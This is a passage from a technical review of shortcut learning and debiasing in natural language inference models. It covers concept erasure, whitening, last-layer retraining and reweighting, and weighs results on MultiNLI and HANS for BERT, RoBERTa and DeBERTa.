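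The minority group contains pairs that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation. A model that scores 60% on this group when a clean model scores 80% has a ψ of 0.25. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered ψ at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. When applied to a clean classifier, adversarial training made it start relying on negation.

The adversary cannot detect this failure. If negation and contradiction agree in 80% of pairs, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy from a representation that encodes contradiction perfectly but not negation. The adversary can therefore be equally accurate on an encoder that has removed negation and one that has kept some of it. In the MultiNLI experiment, the probe's accuracy did stop falling at about the level of the correlation.

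These results are a strong argument against erasing features from data in which they predict the label, but weaker evidence about how a good NLI model should handle negation. Negation is a necessary feature in NLI, yet Kumar and colleagues treat a classifier that ignores it as the ideal. A low ψ is desirable only if the model has also learned to interpret negation, which a classifier cannot learn when trained without negated hypotheses.

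The results also count against amnesic probing, the practice of inferring that a model uses a feature if erasing it lowers accuracy. The clean classifier did not use negation, yet its accuracy collapsed when negation was erased. The same doubt applies less strongly to the overlap experiment on RoBERTa, because its data were balanced.

### Newer erasure methods and tests

Some later methods are designed to preserve task information during erasure. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) jointly estimates the shortcut and task directions and keeps them orthogonal, so that neither estimate includes part of the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, which gives the same guarantee against linear probes as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the representation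 and the task label.

On tasks such as predicting occupations from biographies, SPLICE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the unwanted feature and the label were strongly correlated. But if negation and contradiction are correlated, a linear score that is exactly 1 for every contradiction and −1 for every other pair also covaries with negation, so no method that removes this covariance can keep that score. At best, such a method can keep a score that still classifies every pair correctly, as LEACE did in the two-number example.

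Most recent work on erasure concerns gender and race. *MUtE* (2026), for example, erases both and checks the result with nonlinear probes.

An exception is *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used LEACE to erase negation from individual layers of the smaller BERT. On an NLI test about polarity, erasing it from layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but erasure slightly improved the results when averaged over the deeper layers. The paper's explanation for the improvement is that erasure removed misleading similarities between representations. Because the model started at only 59% accuracy, the results are weak evidence about how a competent NLI model uses negation, but they do show that the effect of erasure can depend on the layer.

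### Reshaping the representation without erasing the feature

A milder approach is to make the shortcut less prominent. One way is whitening, the rescaling step inside LEACE, which makes all directions vary equally. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why it could help. Training with a small penalty on large weights favours the smallest weights that separate the classes, and a feature with a large scale needs only a small weight. In whitened coordinates, ordinary training minimises

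(sum of vₖ²/λₖ over all directions k)

where vₖ is the weight on direction k and λₖ is the variance of the original data along it. If a shortcut has five times the scale of the real feature, its variance is 25 times as large and using it costs a twenty-fifth as much. Whitening the data first makes every λₖ equal to one, which removes this advantage.

In a synthetic test, a shortcut of this scale agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was random at test time. Whitening gave almost perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant noise features than training examples. Holstege and colleagues also report better robustness on standard benchmarks. They cite Kernel-Whitening, a 2022 method by Gao and colleagues, as earlier evidence that whitening can make networks more robust.

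This evidence concerns accuracy and robustness, not extractability. Whitening is reversible as long as every direction has some variance, so it removes no information that a linear probe could use. It may still change compression, because rescaling affects how quickly a probe learns. Since whitening keeps this information, it can help only if the shortcut's influence depends on its scale.

Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, measured both accuracy and how easily shortcuts could be extracted from the representation. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning, reshapes the representation during training. It remains the clearest NLI example of a method that makes shortcuts harder to extract and also improves robustness.

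Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also measured both. Their method, InterpoLL, first uses a TinyBERT to divide the training data into majority examples, which the TinyBERT classifies correctly, and minority examples, which it gets wrong. During training, it replaces the representation of each majority example i with a blend:

zᵢ = (1 − λ) R(xᵢ) + λ R(xⱼ)

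Here R is the encoder, j is a random minority example with the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose i is an entailment with full word overlap and j is an entailment without it. If the encoder records overlap as o·v, the blend contains only (1 − λ)v, or three quarters of the usual signal on average. The final classifier then gets a weaker overlap signal from the examples that would otherwise teach it the shortcut.

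The table shows results for BERT trained on MultiNLI. Correct-n-Contrast is another contrastive method, which Korakakis and colleagues included for comparison.

| Method | HANS | Compression: overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.4% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 69.7% | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 71.9% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 72.4% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
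| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The standard losses made the shortcuts easier to extract, as in Mendelson and Belinkov's study. The figures for the product of experts, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for another method in the same comparison, which suggests a copying error.

Korakakis and colleagues conclude that InterpoLL reduces shortcut features in the representation. The evidence is weak, because InterpoLL's compression is at most 0.2 below the baseline's, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. A safer reading is that InterpoLL raised accuracy on HANS by 13 points and left extractability about the same.

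Another experiment by Korakakis and colleagues suggests that weakening the known shortcuts is not the main reason for the improvement. They removed from MultiNLI all entailments with high overlap and all contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis, then trained both models on the rest. On HANS, the baseline scored 54.3% and InterpoLL 71.9%, a larger gap than with the full data. Blending may therefore help mainly by exposing the classifier to minority examples more often, which is also the intuition they give for the method.

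## Can changing only the final classifier make a model robust?

Retraining only the final classifier can make an NLI model more robust, provided the new training data break the link between the shortcut and the label. On MultiNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy on the weakest group of examples by five to nine points. The improvement may be easy to undo, because in a study of gender bias, retraining the final classifier of a debiased model on biased data brought much of the bias back.

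### Final-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard the final classifier and freeze the encoder.
3. Build a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label, preferably from examples that the encoder has not seen.
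4. Train a new linear classifier on the encoder's representations of that dataset.

For MultiNLI, the shortcut is a negation word in the hypothesis. Three labels, each with and without negation, make six groups. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the number of training pairs in each:

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
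|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 |
| Without negation | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 |

To build the balanced dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all 613 validation pairs from the smallest group, entailments with negation, and randomly drew 613 from each of the other five groups, for a total of 3,678. They did this ten times, trained a classifier on each dataset, and averaged the classifiers' weights.

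In the training data, about 16% of contradictions and 2% of entailments contain a negation word, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 7.4. Suppose everything else in a pair favours entailment by 4 to 1. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given the label, a classifier fitted to the training data will favour contradiction by 7.4 to 4 and get the pair wrong. In the balanced dataset, negation is equally common under every label, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 for entailment. Fitting the classifier to balanced data therefore changes the model's predictions but not how the encoder represents negation.

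Average accuracy would barely register the improvement, since entailments with negation make up less than 1% of the training data. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g / examples in g)

Replacing BERT's final classifier with a newly trained one raised its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 65.9% to 74.7%, while its average accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%. Training the whole model on a group-balanced subset of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%. The encoder thus seems to learn useful features from the large biased dataset, even though the final classifier learns to rely too much on negation.

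### Does robust training improve the features?

Izmailov and colleagues used final-layer retraining to find out why robust training methods work. If such a method gives the encoder better features, its model should still outperform an ordinarily trained one after both get new final classifiers. If the method only changes how the final classifier uses the features, that advantage should disappear.

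The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI under ordinary training and three alternatives. The first alternative gives each label equal total weight, and the second gives each group equal total weight. The third, group DRO, targets the worst-performing group.

| Training method | Original final classifier | Retrained final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| Equal weight for each label | 68.0% | 72.2% |
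| Equal weight for each group | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Group DRO, end of training | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO, best checkpoint | 73.5% | 73.3% |

The original models differ by up to 11.5 points, but retraining their final classifiers reduces the largest difference to 1.7 points. The best group DRO model's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.7. Retraining does not improve that model, so its original final classifier was probably already close to the best for its features. Izmailov and colleagues found similar results on five other datasets and concluded that group robustness methods mostly improve the last layer.

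The result for MultiNLI is less certain than it appears in the table, because the group DRO figures have no error bars. Kirichenko and colleagues also list a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% for group DRO, well above the 73.5% here. A stronger group DRO model might keep more of its lead after retraining. The experiment did not test product of experts or confidence regularisation, so it does not directly explain the gains from those losses.

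The result is compatible with Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that debiasing usually makes shortcuts easier to extract. Retraining the classifier on balanced data measures how well a linear classifier can do the task from the encoder's representation. Two encoders can do equally well on this measure and still differ in how easily a shortcut can be extracted from their representations.

Fine-tuning the encoder was essential on MultiNLI. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a final classifier on a pretrained BERT that had not been fine-tuned, worst-group accuracy was 37.4%, not far above random guessing. On a dataset of bird photos, a standard image benchmark for this problem, it was 88.2% without fine-tuning and 92.9% with it. Success on the bird benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well an encoder learns from biased data, and the MultiNLI results are more informative.

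The choice of pretrained model also made a larger difference than the training method. The next table includes DeBERTa, a newer model than BERT. The last column shows a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting negation, again in the worst group. All the models had five passes of ordinary training.

| Model | Original final classifier | Retrained final classifier | Detecting negation |
|---|---|---|---|
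| BERT-Base, no pretraining | 26.0% | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

DeBERTa-Large was more robust with its original final classifier than either pretrained BERT model was with a new one. Negation was also hardest to detect in DeBERTa-Large and easiest in the BERT without pretraining, which had the lowest accuracy. So being able to detect negation easily in a model is no sign that the model can interpret it. The models differ in size, design and pretraining, so the table can't show whether making negation harder to detect would improve accuracy.

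### How much depends on the balanced data?

Later work found that retraining the last layer could help even when the new data were a random sample of the biased training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that, during training, the representations of all examples with the same label collapse to nearly the same point, and that the position of this point depends mainly on the largest group. The representations of examples held back from training would not have collapsed, so a classifier trained on them might be fairer to small groups.

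The experiments did not support this explanation. On four benchmarks, including MultiNLI with BERT, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. The group balance of the held-out data was a better explanation. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, but did much better when the proportions were more equal.

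Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, one of those that Hill and colleagues analysed, gives a held-out example a weight proportional to

e^(−cp)

where p is the original model's probability for the true label and c is a constant. The full formula also adjusts for the size of each class. With c = 4, an example that the model got badly wrong (p = 0.2) counts about 20 times as much as one it got confidently right (p = 0.95). Entailments with negation tend to be among the examples that the model gets wrong, so their share of the total weight rises. The debiasing losses described earlier use much the same idea, except that here the original model takes the place of the bias-only model and only the final classifier changes.

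Final-layer retraining is still widely used. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for group robustness and uses it to learn a weight for each example, which takes less computation when only the last layer is retrained. But Holstege and colleagues cite studies in which retraining the last layer was not enough, and point out that most such methods require researchers to know the shortcut in advance. In a dataset balanced for negation, for instance, word overlap may still help predict the label.

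A new linear classifier may also favour a shortcut because the shortcut's features have a large scale. Holstege and colleagues report that whitening the representations first can improve Kirichenko and colleagues' method.

### Missing syntax or a missed connection?

The MultiNLI experiments above define groups by negation, so they do not show whether a new final classifier would also fix the overlap shortcut. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked the related question of whether BERT fails on HANS because it lacks the necessary syntactic information or because it has not learned to use that information for NLI.

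They call the first explanation representational inadequacy and the second a missed connection. If BERT has the information about word order but hasn't learned to use it for inference, a few examples of one sentence type should be enough to teach it that word order matters, and the improvement should carry over to other types. If BERT lacks the information, it should need many examples of each type.

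Min and colleagues created new training pairs by taking a sentence from MultiNLI as the premise and swapping its subject and object to form the hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs added.

Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs that test lexical overlap from 28% to 71%. Adding 1,215 raised it to 73%. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on the syntax of the examples.

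The improvement also extended to sentence types not among the added pairs. In each table cell, the first figure is for pairs where the overlap rule is wrong, and the second is for pairs where it is right.

| Sentence type in HANS | No added pairs: rule wrong / right | 1,215 added pairs: rule wrong / right |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41% / 100% | 89% / 86% |
| Relative clause | 33% / 99% | 83% / 89% |
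| Conjunction | 45% / 83% | 81% / 66% |
| Passive | 1% / 100% | 13% / 67% |

Part of the change is that the model predicts entailment less often overall, which explains why accuracy fell where the rule is right. But this cannot explain the results for prepositional phrases, where the average of the two figures rose from about 71% to 88%. There the model got better at telling the two cases apart, which is good evidence for a missed connection.

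On passives, however, the added pairs lowered average accuracy from about 51% to 40%, which is worse than random guessing. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* notes that passives are rare in MultiNLI, but adding 1,215 passive pairs did not help either. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not give it a strong enough representation of passives. In McCoy and colleagues' earlier experiment, BERT did learn passives from 30,000 HANS-like examples, as the inadequacy explanation would predict. The model also still largely followed the subsequence and constituent rules, with accuracy of 23% and 18% where those rules give the wrong answer.

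These results do not show that a new final classifier would be enough, because Min and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, and the added pairs could also have changed the encoder. For example, BERT may compute who did what to whom in its middle layers but lose that information before the last layer. Fine-tuning the whole model could then carry the information through to the last layer, which retraining only the final classifier could not do.

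### Does retraining on biased data bring the bias back?

The same procedure can show whether a new final classifier can still relearn the shortcut when it is trained on top of a debiased model's encoder with the original biased data.

The closest evidence is about gender bias. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They debiased the training data either by subsampling or oversampling it so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, or by scrubbing it, which removes first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband". They then froze the encoder and trained a new final classifier on the original data.

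To measure bias, they calculated how much more often the model recognised women than men in each occupation, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in it. A correlation of 0 means the model's errors do not follow the gender balance of occupations. Compression again measures how easily a probe can extract gender.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation before retraining | After retraining |
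|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed by far the most effective method until the final classifier was replaced. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. In a separate test, they used subsampled data to train only a final classifier on top of a RoBERTa model that they had not fine-tuned. This also reduced bias, although the representations could not have changed.

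They conclude that compression predicts how much bias returns. The table only partly supports this. Scrubbing led to the lowest compression and the smallest increase in the correlation, but the scrubbed and subsampled models ended up almost equally biased on this measure. Across all their models, compression explained about 5% of the variation in the correlation before retraining and 30% after. How much bias returned also depended on the measure. Another measure compares the true occupations of men and women who received the same prediction. The subsampled model scored 1.22 on it before retraining and 1.32 after, compared with more than 9 for the ordinary model.

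Debiasing lasted better in a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Adding copies of the training examples with the genders swapped reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. After retraining on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for an ordinary model retrained the same way, so more than half of the improvement remained. Gender was also harder to extract from this model than from the ordinary one, which suggests that the encoder had changed.

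Searches up to October 2026 found no study of this test on a debiased NLI model. The closest is Stacey and colleagues' test on frozen hypothesis vectors, but the classifiers in that test were not given the premise. A new NLI classifier would also have the premise, which is better evidence than the cues, so it might rely less on them.

Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models are obvious candidates for the test, because overlap is still easy to read from their representations. Since most overlapping pairs in MultiNLI are entailments, a new final classifier could relearn the overlap rule, though how far it would do so is hard to predict. Debiasing may also have made information about word order easier to use, which would make overlap less useful to the classifier. Researchers could retrain the final classifiers of a debiased BERT and a baseline on the same held-out sample of MultiNLI, with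 its usual biases, and compare their HANS scores. If the debiased model lost its whole advantage, its robustness would have depended on the final classifier. Any remaining advantage would have to come from the encoder.

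## Does a debiased model stop relying on shortcuts?

Debiasing usually makes a model rely less on the shortcut it targets, but the model may then rely more on another one. In a controlled experiment, some BERT models debiased against one shortcut almost always followed a second one and were no better at the task. Evidence from natural data is less direct but also suggests that the gains are often narrow.

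A model that scores better on HANS after debiasing may still rely on shortcuts, because it could have replaced one shortcut with another, and nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in MultiNLI.

### A test with two planted shortcuts

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by building six datasets and planting the shortcuts themselves. Each example is a pair of sequences with one of two labels. Three of the datasets use sequences of ten numbers, and the other three use English sentences.

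| Task | What determines the label | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first number of sequence 1 is greater than the first number of sequence 2 | 5,000 |
| Sum | Whether the first five numbers of sequence 1 have the greater sum | 5,000 |
| Factorisation | Whether the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13 | 5,000 |
| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | 2,808 |
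| Logical inference | Whether a list of people satisfies a statement with "and" and "or" | 20,000 |
| Commonsense inference | Whether a pronoun refers to the person named in the hypothesis | 2,080 |

Every dataset has a targeted shortcut, which the researchers debias against, and a hidden one, which they leave alone. In the commonsense task, one premise is "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", and the hypothesis has "the sniper" in place of "he". Both sentences are preceded by "In the story". For the targeted shortcut, "In" becomes "Inside" to signal entailment or "Within" to signal non-entailment. For the hidden shortcut, the opening becomes "In the story being told" or "In the story being narrated", and matching openings signal entailment. These changes don't affect the true label, so both shortcuts are irrelevant features, unlike negation.

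The researchers debiased BERT with reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation. They supplied probabilities that depended only on the targeted shortcut, using 0.5 for pairs without it, so they did not need to train a bias-only model.

To measure reliance on a shortcut, they calculated how often the model predicts the label that the shortcut suggests:

reliance on w₁ = sum over t and w₂ of P(y′ | w₁, w₂, t) P(w₂) P(t)

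Here y′ is the suggested label, w₁ is the shortcut of interest, w₂ is the other shortcut and t is the feature that determines the true label. The calculation assumes that all three features are independent and the two labels are equally common. A model that ignores the shortcut therefore agrees with it half the time, so a score of 0.5 means no reliance. A model that gets every pair right also scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the model always follows the shortcut.

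With ordinary training, reliance on the targeted shortcut was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and the product of experts reduced it to between 0.47 and 0.50 in all six tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is reliance on the hidden shortcut, and the second is accuracy on pairs without either shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
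|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 / 94.5% | 0.590 / 94.0% | 0.603 / 94.0% | 0.587 / 85.5% |
| Sum | 0.606 / 83.0% | 0.904 / 80.1% | 0.627 / 80.8% | 0.563 / 76.8% |
| Factorisation | 0.687 / 49.9% | 0.995 / 49.9% | 0.992 / 50.0% | 0.760 / 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 / 67.6% | 0.999 / 67.1% | 1.000 / 70.1% | 0.825 / 66.6% |
| Logical inference | 0.637 / 100.0% | 0.904 / 99.7% | 0.746 / 93.8% | 0.627 / 99.1% |
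| Commonsense inference | 0.727 / 50.2% | 1.000 / 51.1% | 1.000 / 50.6% | 0.652 / 49.8% |

The clearest case is commonsense inference, where reliance on the targeted shortcut fell from 0.924 to 0.474 with reweighting and 0.477 with the product of experts, while reliance on the hidden shortcut rose to 1.000. Accuracy without shortcuts stayed near 50%, so the models had switched from one shortcut to the other without learning to resolve pronouns.

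Debiasing rarely improved accuracy on the clean pairs in any task. The only gain of more than one point came from the product of experts on lexical inference, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.1%.

The losses probably explain the switch. In ordinary training, the targeted shortcut already solves many examples, so learning the hidden one lowers the loss only a little. Reweighting and the product of experts remove most of the benefit of using the targeted shortcut but not the benefit of using the hidden one. If BERT can't learn the task itself, the hidden shortcut is the main useful signal left.

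Ravichander and colleagues' claim that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden shortcut holds for reweighting and the product of experts, but not for confidence regularisation, which reduced it in three of the six tasks. Confidence regularisation also left models more reliant on the targeted shortcut than the other two methods did, with a reliance of 0.683 in the commonsense task.

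A challenge set could easily miss such a switch. Suppose researchers test the debiased commonsense models on pairs where "Inside" and "Within" point to the wrong label, but the matching openings still point to the right one. The models would score close to 100%, even though they do no better than chance without a cue.

### What if there is only one shortcut?

Ravichander and colleagues also built versions of the datasets without the hidden shortcut. On this version of the greater-number task, reweighting raised accuracy on clean pairs from 86.7% to 95.5%, and the product of experts raised it to 95.2%. Reliance on the remaining shortcut fell from 0.892 to about 0.50. BERT could learn this task, but the shortcut had hindered it.

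None of the other five tasks shows a comparable gain. Accuracy on the sum task fell from 85.3% to 83.2% with reweighting and to 69.8% with the product of experts. Reweighting also lowered accuracy on logical inference from 99.9% to 90.0%. Accuracy on factorisation and commonsense inference stayed close to 50%, with a best result of 52.8%, although the models had largely stopped using the shortcut.

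Taking away a shortcut therefore doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. The researchers compared the tasks' difficulty using online code length, the measure from which compression is calculated. Encoding the labels took about 0.24 bits per pair for the greater-number task, 0.43 for the sum task and 1.0 for the factorisation task, where the model achieved no compression.

This measure is less informative for the sentence tasks. All three needed about one bit per label, yet BERT solved logical inference almost perfectly. The codes covered only 476 pairs per task, while BERT trained on 20,000 pairs for logical inference, so a high code length may mean only that a task needs more data.

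In further tests on lexical inference, reweighting and the product of experts worked better with larger datasets. When the researchers added wrong labels, these two methods made models rely more on the hidden shortcut, while confidence regularisation left them more reliant on the targeted one.

These datasets are much simpler than MultiNLI. They contain at most two shortcuts, which are independent of each other and have no effect on meaning. The true labels contain no errors unless the researchers add them. MultiNLI has many weaker cues that overlap, and some of them, such as negation, are useful for inference. The experiments show that debiasing can make a model switch shortcuts, but not how often this happens in practice. However, the pattern is not unique to BERT, since DeBERTa-large behaved similarly on the three sentence tasks.

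### Balancing thousands of words at once

On natural data, researchers can at least target many cues together. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to remove the link between individual words and labels. They gave each training example i a weight qᵢ and looked for weights that satisfy, for every word and every label,

(total weight of examples with the word and the label) / (total weight of examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

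They applied this condition to 3,866 words for SNLI. They also used QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. On MultiNLI, the method worsened the average imbalance from 0.022 to 0.084, perhaps because the words there were already fairly balanced.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and tested it on examples containing the words most strongly associated with each label. For each word, they split the examples into those with its usual label and those with another label. They argue that a model that does not use these associations should be equally accurate on both groups. A permutation test gives the probability that accuracy would be higher on the usual-label group by at least the observed amount if the model's errors fell at random.

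The table shows the average imbalance for words and for two-word phrases, before and after weighting. The last column gives the largest p-value from three runs, which is the weakest evidence of bias among the three.

| Dataset | Imbalance: words | Imbalance: two-word phrases | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 2 × 10⁻²³ → 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.053 → 0.76 |
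| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ → 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Strong evidence of bias remained on SNLI and QQP, but not on QNLI, where it had been weak from the start. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because recurrent networks trained from scratch on the weighted data also showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models recover the word associations through phrases, whose imbalance across labels increased. The word "nobody" shows how this can happen, because 2,368 pairs containing it in SNLI's training data are contradictions and only 13 are not. To balance the three labels, those 13 pairs would need two thirds of the total weight, so each would count on average about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Any phrase that recurs in the 13 pairs would then seem to strongly indicate their labels.

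Serrano and colleagues conclude that reducing bias is not purely a "data problem", but their results only partly support this. On SNLI, the weights reduced the average imbalance by only 30%, so it isn't surprising that models still learned some of it. The p-values also measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the bias, and on a large test set a small difference in accuracy can produce a tiny p-value. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder. The researchers note that these examples may be of lower quality and that a model sees less variety among them.

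### How far do the gains extend?

If debiasing led models to do the task properly, debiasing against one shortcut should also help on tests for other shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI and debiased it against word overlap, hypothesis cues or sentence length. Each cell for a debiased model gives the score for reweighting first, then the score for a product of experts.

| Test set | Baseline | Against overlap | Against hypothesis cues | Against length |
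|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 72.2 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| MultiNLI pairs that go against surface cues | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| MultiNLI pairs with mismatched lengths | 82.2 | 82.3 / 81.7 | 81.6 / 81.1 | 82.6 / 82.7 |
| Four general datasets, average | 58.0 | 56.8 / 56.6 | 57.5 / 56.7 | 57.9 / 57.5 |

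Debiasing against overlap raised the HANS score by five to seven points but lowered the score on the pairs that go against surface cues by three to four. Debiasing against length lowered the HANS score by four to seven points. None of the methods improved the average on the general datasets.

Liu and colleagues say that each method helps on the test set for the shortcut it targets, but their evidence is good only for overlap. When the target was hypothesis cues, the product of experts slightly lowered both relevant scores, and most of the other differences are below one point. The scores are medians of three runs, so differences this small may be noise.

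Combining the three corrections in one model did not solve the problem. Multiplying the three example weights reduced the HANS score to 54.6, and multiplying the predictions of all the bias-only models gave 61.5. Combining the outputs of three separately reweighted models worked better, scoring 72.5 on HANS with little or no loss elsewhere. But Liu and colleagues did not compare this with a combination of three baseline models, which might also have beaten a single baseline model.

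More recent results show a similar pattern. In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, the established methods that improved BERT's HANS score made almost no difference on a set of stress tests, which include spelling errors and irrelevant additions such as "and true is true". Models trained with these methods scored between 61.9% and 63.1%, compared with 62.9% for the baseline and 66.5% for InterpoLL.

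Some benefits of debiasing do extend beyond the test for the targeted shortcut. *Looking at the Overlooked* tested models on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 generated and crowdworkers checked. WANLI seems to contain fewer artefacts than MultiNLI. A product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on it from 56.9% to 71.6% and RoBERTa's from 59.7% to 73.4%.

### The opposite error at low overlap

The same study measured the reverse bias, in which models treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, on entailed and then non-entailed SNLI pairs.

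| Hypothesis words in the premise | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% / 13.3% | 99.7% / 17.6% |
| At least 80%, but not all | 92.9% / 83.0% | 95.9% / 92.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% / 91.9% | 85.8% / 90.2% |
| Under 20%, but not none | 55.5% / 96.7% | 68.6% / 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% / 95.2% | 77.2% / 93.6% |

The models label nearly everything as entailment when the premise and hypothesis have full word overlap, but miss many entailments when they have little. Debiasing did not fix these missed entailments, and HANS can't be used to detect them because all its pairs have full overlap.

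Lack of knowledge could explain some of the missed entailments. One entailed pair has the premise "A couple sits in the grass" and the hypothesis "People are outside". To label it correctly, a model must have learned that a couple are people and that grass usually grows outdoors. If it hasn't, it will predict non-entailment even without a rule about overlap. Debiasing could remove such a rule, but it would not teach the model these facts.

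### What does a better HANS score measure?

A model could score higher on HANS because it relies less on overlap, or because it has learned to handle the kinds of sentences that HANS contains. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* shows how much the choice of test matters by comparing HANS with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Neither of the two models it tested was debiased.

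| Model | Non-entailed HANS pairs | Non-entailed MultiNLI pairs, high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large shows little reliance on word overlap. Joshi, Pan and He attribute the difference from its HANS results to constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive and adverbs like "probably". A model may fail on these constructions because it has not learned how they affect inference. If so, some of the gain on HANS after debiasing could come from learning these constructions.

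The two tests also differ in the amount of overlap. Unlike the HANS pairs, many of the MultiNLI pairs probably contain a new word that reveals the answer, such as "women" where the premise has "men". The results by overlap group suggest that this difference matters a great deal. On SNLI, which contains ordinary captions, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 83.0% with nearly full overlap and only 13.3% with full overlap, almost the same as the two figures in Joshi and colleagues' comparison. Unfamiliar constructions may therefore explain less of the gap than Joshi and colleagues suggest. But non-entailed pairs with full overlap are very rare in SNLI, and *Looking at the Overlooked* warns that such minority groups contain labelling errors, so the 13.3% may be too low.

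The simplified representation z = u + o·v helps separate the two causes. In HANS, o is 1 for every pair. If debiasing only stops overlap from raising the entailment score, the score falls by the same amount for all HANS pairs. The model then gets more non-entailed pairs right and may get more entailed pairs wrong, but their ranking by score does not change.

In *Looking at the Overlooked*, much of the effect of product-of-experts training on BERT looks like a shift toward predicting non-entailment. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.5% to 71.6%, so overall accuracy rose by only three points.

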